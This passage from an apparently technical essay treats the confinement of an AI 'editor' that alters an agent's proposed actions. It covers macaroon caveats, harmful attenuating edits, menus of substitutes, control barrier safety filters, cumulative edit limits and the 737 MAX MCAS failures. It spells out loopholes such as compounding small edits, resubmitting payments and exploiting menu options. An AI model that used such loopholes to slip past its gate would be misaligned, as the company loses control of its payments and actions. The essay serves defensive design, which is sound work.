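A chain of codes prevents the user from removing the caveats. The service has a secret key $k$, and the macaroon has an identifier $id$ and caveats $c_1, \ldots, c_n$. The codes are

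$$t_0 = \text{MAC}(k, id), \qquad t_i = \text{MAC}(t_{i-1}, c_i).$$

$\text{MAC}$ is a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Nobody can feasibly produce the right code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The macaroon contains only the last code, $t_n$. Its holder can add another caveat by using $t_n$ as the key, but removing caveat $c_n$ would require $t_{n-1}$, which the holder doesn't have. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from $k$ and rejects the macaroon if the last code doesn't match.

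If $R(c)$ is the set of requests that satisfy caveat $c$, the macaroon permits

$$R(c_1) \cap R(c_2) \cap \cdots \cap R(c_n).$$

Adding another caveat can shrink this set or leave it unchanged but cannot enlarge it, so nobody has to judge whether a new caveat is a restriction. For example, when several caveats give an expiry time, the earliest applies, and adding a later one has no effect (Madden, 2024).

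The company could use macaroons to confine its editor. The payment program would issue a broad macaroon to the harness, and for each proposal the harness would derive a narrow one with caveats such as "payee is Northgate, amount is at most 900, invoice is 4471". The editor would get only the narrow one. It could still lower the amount, but the payment program would reject a request to pay Calder Press. A caveat can also require proof from another service, such as proof that a manager approved the payment.

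This makes the payment program enforce the editor's limits, so the company has to trust it to test every caveat correctly. The program also has to protect $k$, because anyone with that key can write a macaroon with any caveats they like. Birgisson and colleagues point out that only the issuing service can verify a macaroon, since verification needs the key.

Macaroons and the grants in L3M both limit what a holder may request. Eisenach and colleagues prove that in L3M a new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's. But neither macaroons nor grants determine which permitted request the holder makes, or how often. An editor with the macaroon for invoice 4471 could pay Northgate 900 dollars several times unless the payment program checks whether it has already paid that invoice.

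### When doing less causes more harm

An attenuating edit can leave out the part of an action that made the rest safe.

Suppose the agent writes an email telling two colleagues and an electrician that the power to a packing machine will come back on at two o'clock. The checker removes the electrician from the recipients because the electrician's address is outside the company. At two o'clock the colleagues switch on the power while the electrician is still working on the machine. If the checker had blocked the email, the colleagues wouldn't have known to switch it on.

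Lowering an amount can have a similar result. Northgate's contract might add a fee to any bill that the company doesn't pay in full by the due date. A refusal would also incur that fee, but a part payment sometimes has consequences that a refusal doesn't. In many legal systems, paying part of an old debt restarts the period in which the creditor can sue for the rest. If the company disputes the debt, paying 50 dollars could be worse than paying all of it or none of it.

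Narrowing a path limits what a program can read, which may mislead the agent. For example, an agent might search the folder `/projects` for anything that uses a file before deleting it. If the editor restricts the search to `/projects/website`, the agent might find nothing and delete a file that another project needs. A path that looks narrower may also not be, because a folder can contain a link to a different part of the disk. L3M therefore checks links at run time as well as the text of the path.

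Even making a call read-only can cause harm. Suppose the agent collects bills from a queue with a call that also marks each one as taken. If the editor makes that call read-only, the bills stay on the queue. The agent pays them, finds them again on its next run and pays them again.

Database filters show how removing text can widen an action. This command deletes old invoices that the company has already paid:

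`DELETE FROM invoices WHERE paid = true AND year < 2019`

An editor that shortens a deletion command by removing the condition `paid = true` causes the database to delete unpaid invoices as well. Adding a condition can also widen the deletion if the editor joins it with `OR` instead of `AND`, which can only narrow it. Macaroons, a type of access token, avoid this problem because a request must satisfy every caveat attached to the token, so adding a caveat can't widen access.

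Some actions are safe only when the whole sequence runs. To move its rent payments to a new bank, the company must set up a new standing order and then cancel the old one. An editor that removes the first step leaves the landlord unpaid. A veto-only checker that judges the steps separately can cause the same problem by refusing the first and allowing the second. Treating the two steps as one action that runs completely or not at all prevents the problem in both cases.

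A gate could reject some of these edits if it counted their consequences as effects. Reducing the Northgate payment from 900 dollars to 500 would then not be an attenuating edit, because it causes a late fee. But the gate would need information about the terms of Northgate's contract and, in the first example, about who was working on the machine. Fixed code can compare direct effects, such as who receives a message, but it can't predict everything that follows from them.

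The company can reduce the danger by allowing attenuating edits only where it would accept any part of the original action. Deleting six of ten temporary files is usually fine, and so is giving a file fewer permissions than the agent requested. Where a partial action might do harm, the checker should have to allow or refuse the whole call.

Even harmless attenuating edits give the editor more discretion than a veto would. An editor that can remove any of a message's ten recipients can choose among 1,024 recipient lists, from the original to an empty one, which amounts to ten bits of discretion, compared with one bit for a veto.

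### A short menu of substitutes

The company can write the possible substitutes for a call in advance, instead of restricting how the editor changes it. For a payment, the options might be to hold the bill, ask the manager or pay the amount up to the limit. The editor returns the number of the option it chooses, and the harness builds the call. If the editor can also allow or refuse the original call, it has five possible outputs, or about 2.3 bits of discretion.

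These substitutes don't need to do less than the original action, so a menu can include repairs that an attenuating edit can't make, such as redirecting a file to a sandbox. AgentSpec's `invoke_action` is close to a menu with one item, because the rule's author has already chosen the substitute.

A menu stays short only if the editor can't fill in the arguments. If the editor can write any invoice number in `hold_invoice(n)`, that one item lets it hold any bill the company has ever received. The harness should copy the invoice number from the agent's proposal instead.

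The company also has to trust whoever writes the menu to choose actions that are safe whenever the editor might select them. Stopping is usually safe for a robot, but not on a level crossing. If an action is safe only in some situations, the gate has to check the situation before the action runs.

An attacker may also want a substitute to run. Suppose the menu includes suspending a supplier that sends a suspicious bill. A rival of Northgate could send a crudely forged bill in Northgate's name, and the editor, working as intended, would suspend Northgate.

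### The nearest safe command

Control engineers can restrict an editor so that it has almost no choice. A controller proposes a numerical command, such as a speed or a steering angle. If the command violates a safety condition, a *safety filter* replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the filter leaves the command unchanged.

One kind of filter uses a *control barrier function*, $h(x)$, which gives the safety margin when the machine is in state $x$. The machine is safe as long as $h(x) \geq 0$. If its motion follows $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command, the filter solves

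$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) \geq -\alpha h(x).$$

The left side of the condition is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The condition limits how fast the margin can shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller, so the margin never falls below zero.

For example, a cart has to stay at least two metres from a wall, and the controller sets its speed directly. If $d$ is the distance to the wall in metres, the margin is $d - 2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the cart may approach the wall at up to $0.5(d - 2)$ metres per second. At ten metres, the limit is four metres per second, so the filter leaves a proposed speed of three metres per second unchanged. At four metres, it lowers the same proposal to one metre per second, and at two metres the cart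 has to stop.

A *predictive safety filter* plans several steps ahead. It looks for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the proposed command and ends in a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely. It runs the first command and keeps the rest in case the next search fails. The black-box Simplex system also keeps a safe plan in reserve, but it accepts or rejects the proposed plan instead of looking for the closest safe command.

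A control barrier filter of this form has no discretion over which command it returns. Its condition is linear in $u$, so if any command satisfies it, exactly one is nearest. But the filter is still part of the trusted base, along with the definition of the margin, the model of how the machine moves and the program that finds the nearest command. Engineers also have to show that the machine can always carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition. For example, a cart with weak brakes might not slow down as quickly as the filter requires. Shields, which apply a similar idea to systems that move in discrete steps, also depend on a correct formal safety property.

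The company also has to trust the sensors. If the sensor reports that the wall is 20 metres away when it is only three, the filter will allow a speed of nine metres per second and still satisfy its formula.

Most agent actions have no useful measure of distance between them. 500 dollars is closer to 900 than 100 is, but there is no meaningful way to say which payee is "closest" to another. If the filter compared spellings, it might change a payment to Halden Trading, which is not on the list, into a payment to Holden Trading, an unrelated firm. These filters suit agents that set physical quantities, such as a building's temperature, much better than agents that send messages or choose suppliers.

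### Small edits can add up

Limiting each edit doesn't necessarily limit what many edits can do together. If each edit can change an amount by at most $\delta$ dollars, $n$ edits can change the total by as much as $n\delta$ dollars, which grows with every edit.

Repeated edits to the same proposal are easier to control. If one edit does less than the original and another does less than the first edit, the result still does less than the original. But changes that each stay within a tolerance can compound. If the editor can change any amount by up to ten per cent, and the harness runs it ten times, comparing each result only with the previous one, a 900-dollar bill could grow to about 2,334 dollars. The gate should therefore compare every edit with the agent's original proposal.

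That comparison doesn't help with edits to different proposals. An editor could remove the same person from each of 50 emails, so that they never heard about a project they were supposed to supervise. Reduced payments can also add up to more than the original proposal. If the editor cuts the payment on Northgate's 900-dollar bill to 500 dollars, and the agent resubmits the bill and gets the same edit, the company pays 1,000 dollars.

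The gate can enforce a cumulative limit by recording the size of every edit and rejecting any that would take the total over a fixed allowance. It should add increases and decreases together rather than let them cancel out, since otherwise the editor could overpay one supplier and underpay another by the same amount without using any of its allowance. The editor must have no way to reset the record. Someone also has to decide how often the allowance renews, because one that renews every minute may limit very little.

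### MCAS and the limits of its authority

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control system, MCAS, that limited the size of each movement it made but not the total. MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail that helps determine whether the nose pitches up or down. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down. It worked only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. It added its own commands instead of editing the pilots'. Engineers call the distance such a system can move a control surface its "authority".

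The original design allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and more than quadrupled its authority by raising the maximum to 2.5 degrees, according to a 2020 report by the majority staff of the US House Transportation Committee.

The new limit applied to each activation. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that every command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. The pilots could move it back with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still indicated a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again, so the pilots' corrections helped trigger the next movement. Similarly, an agent that tries to correct an underpayment gives the editor another payment to change.

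Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots could counter each movement with the control column, then use the switch to relieve the force on it. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found in their 2019 report that this assumption failed for repeated movements. Without enough correction in between, the movements could push the stabilizer to its maximum deflection. The elevator, which the control column moves, could not then compensate.

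On Lion Air flight 610, a faulty sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes by MCAS, part of the aircraft's flight-control software. The pilots countered them, but they didn't fully counter the last few. By the end, the force on the control column exceeded 100 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after another false sensor reading activated MCAS.

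According to the KNKT, Boeing's simulator tests never included MCAS moving the stabilizer by the full 2.5 degrees, but Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had tested MCAS to its maximum authority. The tests did not reproduce the false sensor reading or the alarms that came with it, and even a successful test of one full movement wouldn't show that pilots could handle several in a row.

Boeing had already built a more restricted version of MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version could move the stabilizer only once per activation, used at least two sensors, and stopped if the pilots pulled back on the column. On the 737 MAX, pulling back normally interrupted automatic nose-down movements, but not those from MCAS.

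Boeing's later changes limit MCAS's total movement as well as each individual movement. When the sensors detect a steep angle, MCAS can activate only once until the angle returns to a low value. It also has to stop while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. This limit depends on the aircraft's actual condition, so earlier movements count towards it. MCAS also compares two sensors, so a single false reading is less likely to activate it.

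The company could apply similar limits to its editor. The gate could allow one edit per invoice and send the bill to the manager if the agent submitted it again. It could also reject any payment that would take the total paid to Northgate above the bill. The table compares these limits with the other restrictions.

| Restriction | What the editor can no longer do | What it can still do | Tools with a usable order on actions |
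| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attenuating edits | Choose a new payee, recipient or file | Remove the part that made an action safe | Payments to a fixed payee, recipient lists, file permissions and filters joined by "and"; not shell commands or free text |
| Macaroons | Make requests outside the caveats | Make any request within them, repeatedly unless the service keeps count | Services whose requests have defined fields, such as a file, an operation or an expiry time |
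| Fixed menu | Write its own action | Choose a listed action at a harmful moment | No order needed, so any tool can have a menu |
| Nearest safe command | Choose freely among safe commands | Cause harm if a sensor or model is wrong | Speeds, angles, temperatures and other quantities with a reliable physical model |
| Cumulative limit | Make a large total change through many small edits | Use its whole allowance where it does most harm | Tools whose effects the gate can count, such as dollars paid, messages sent or files deleted |
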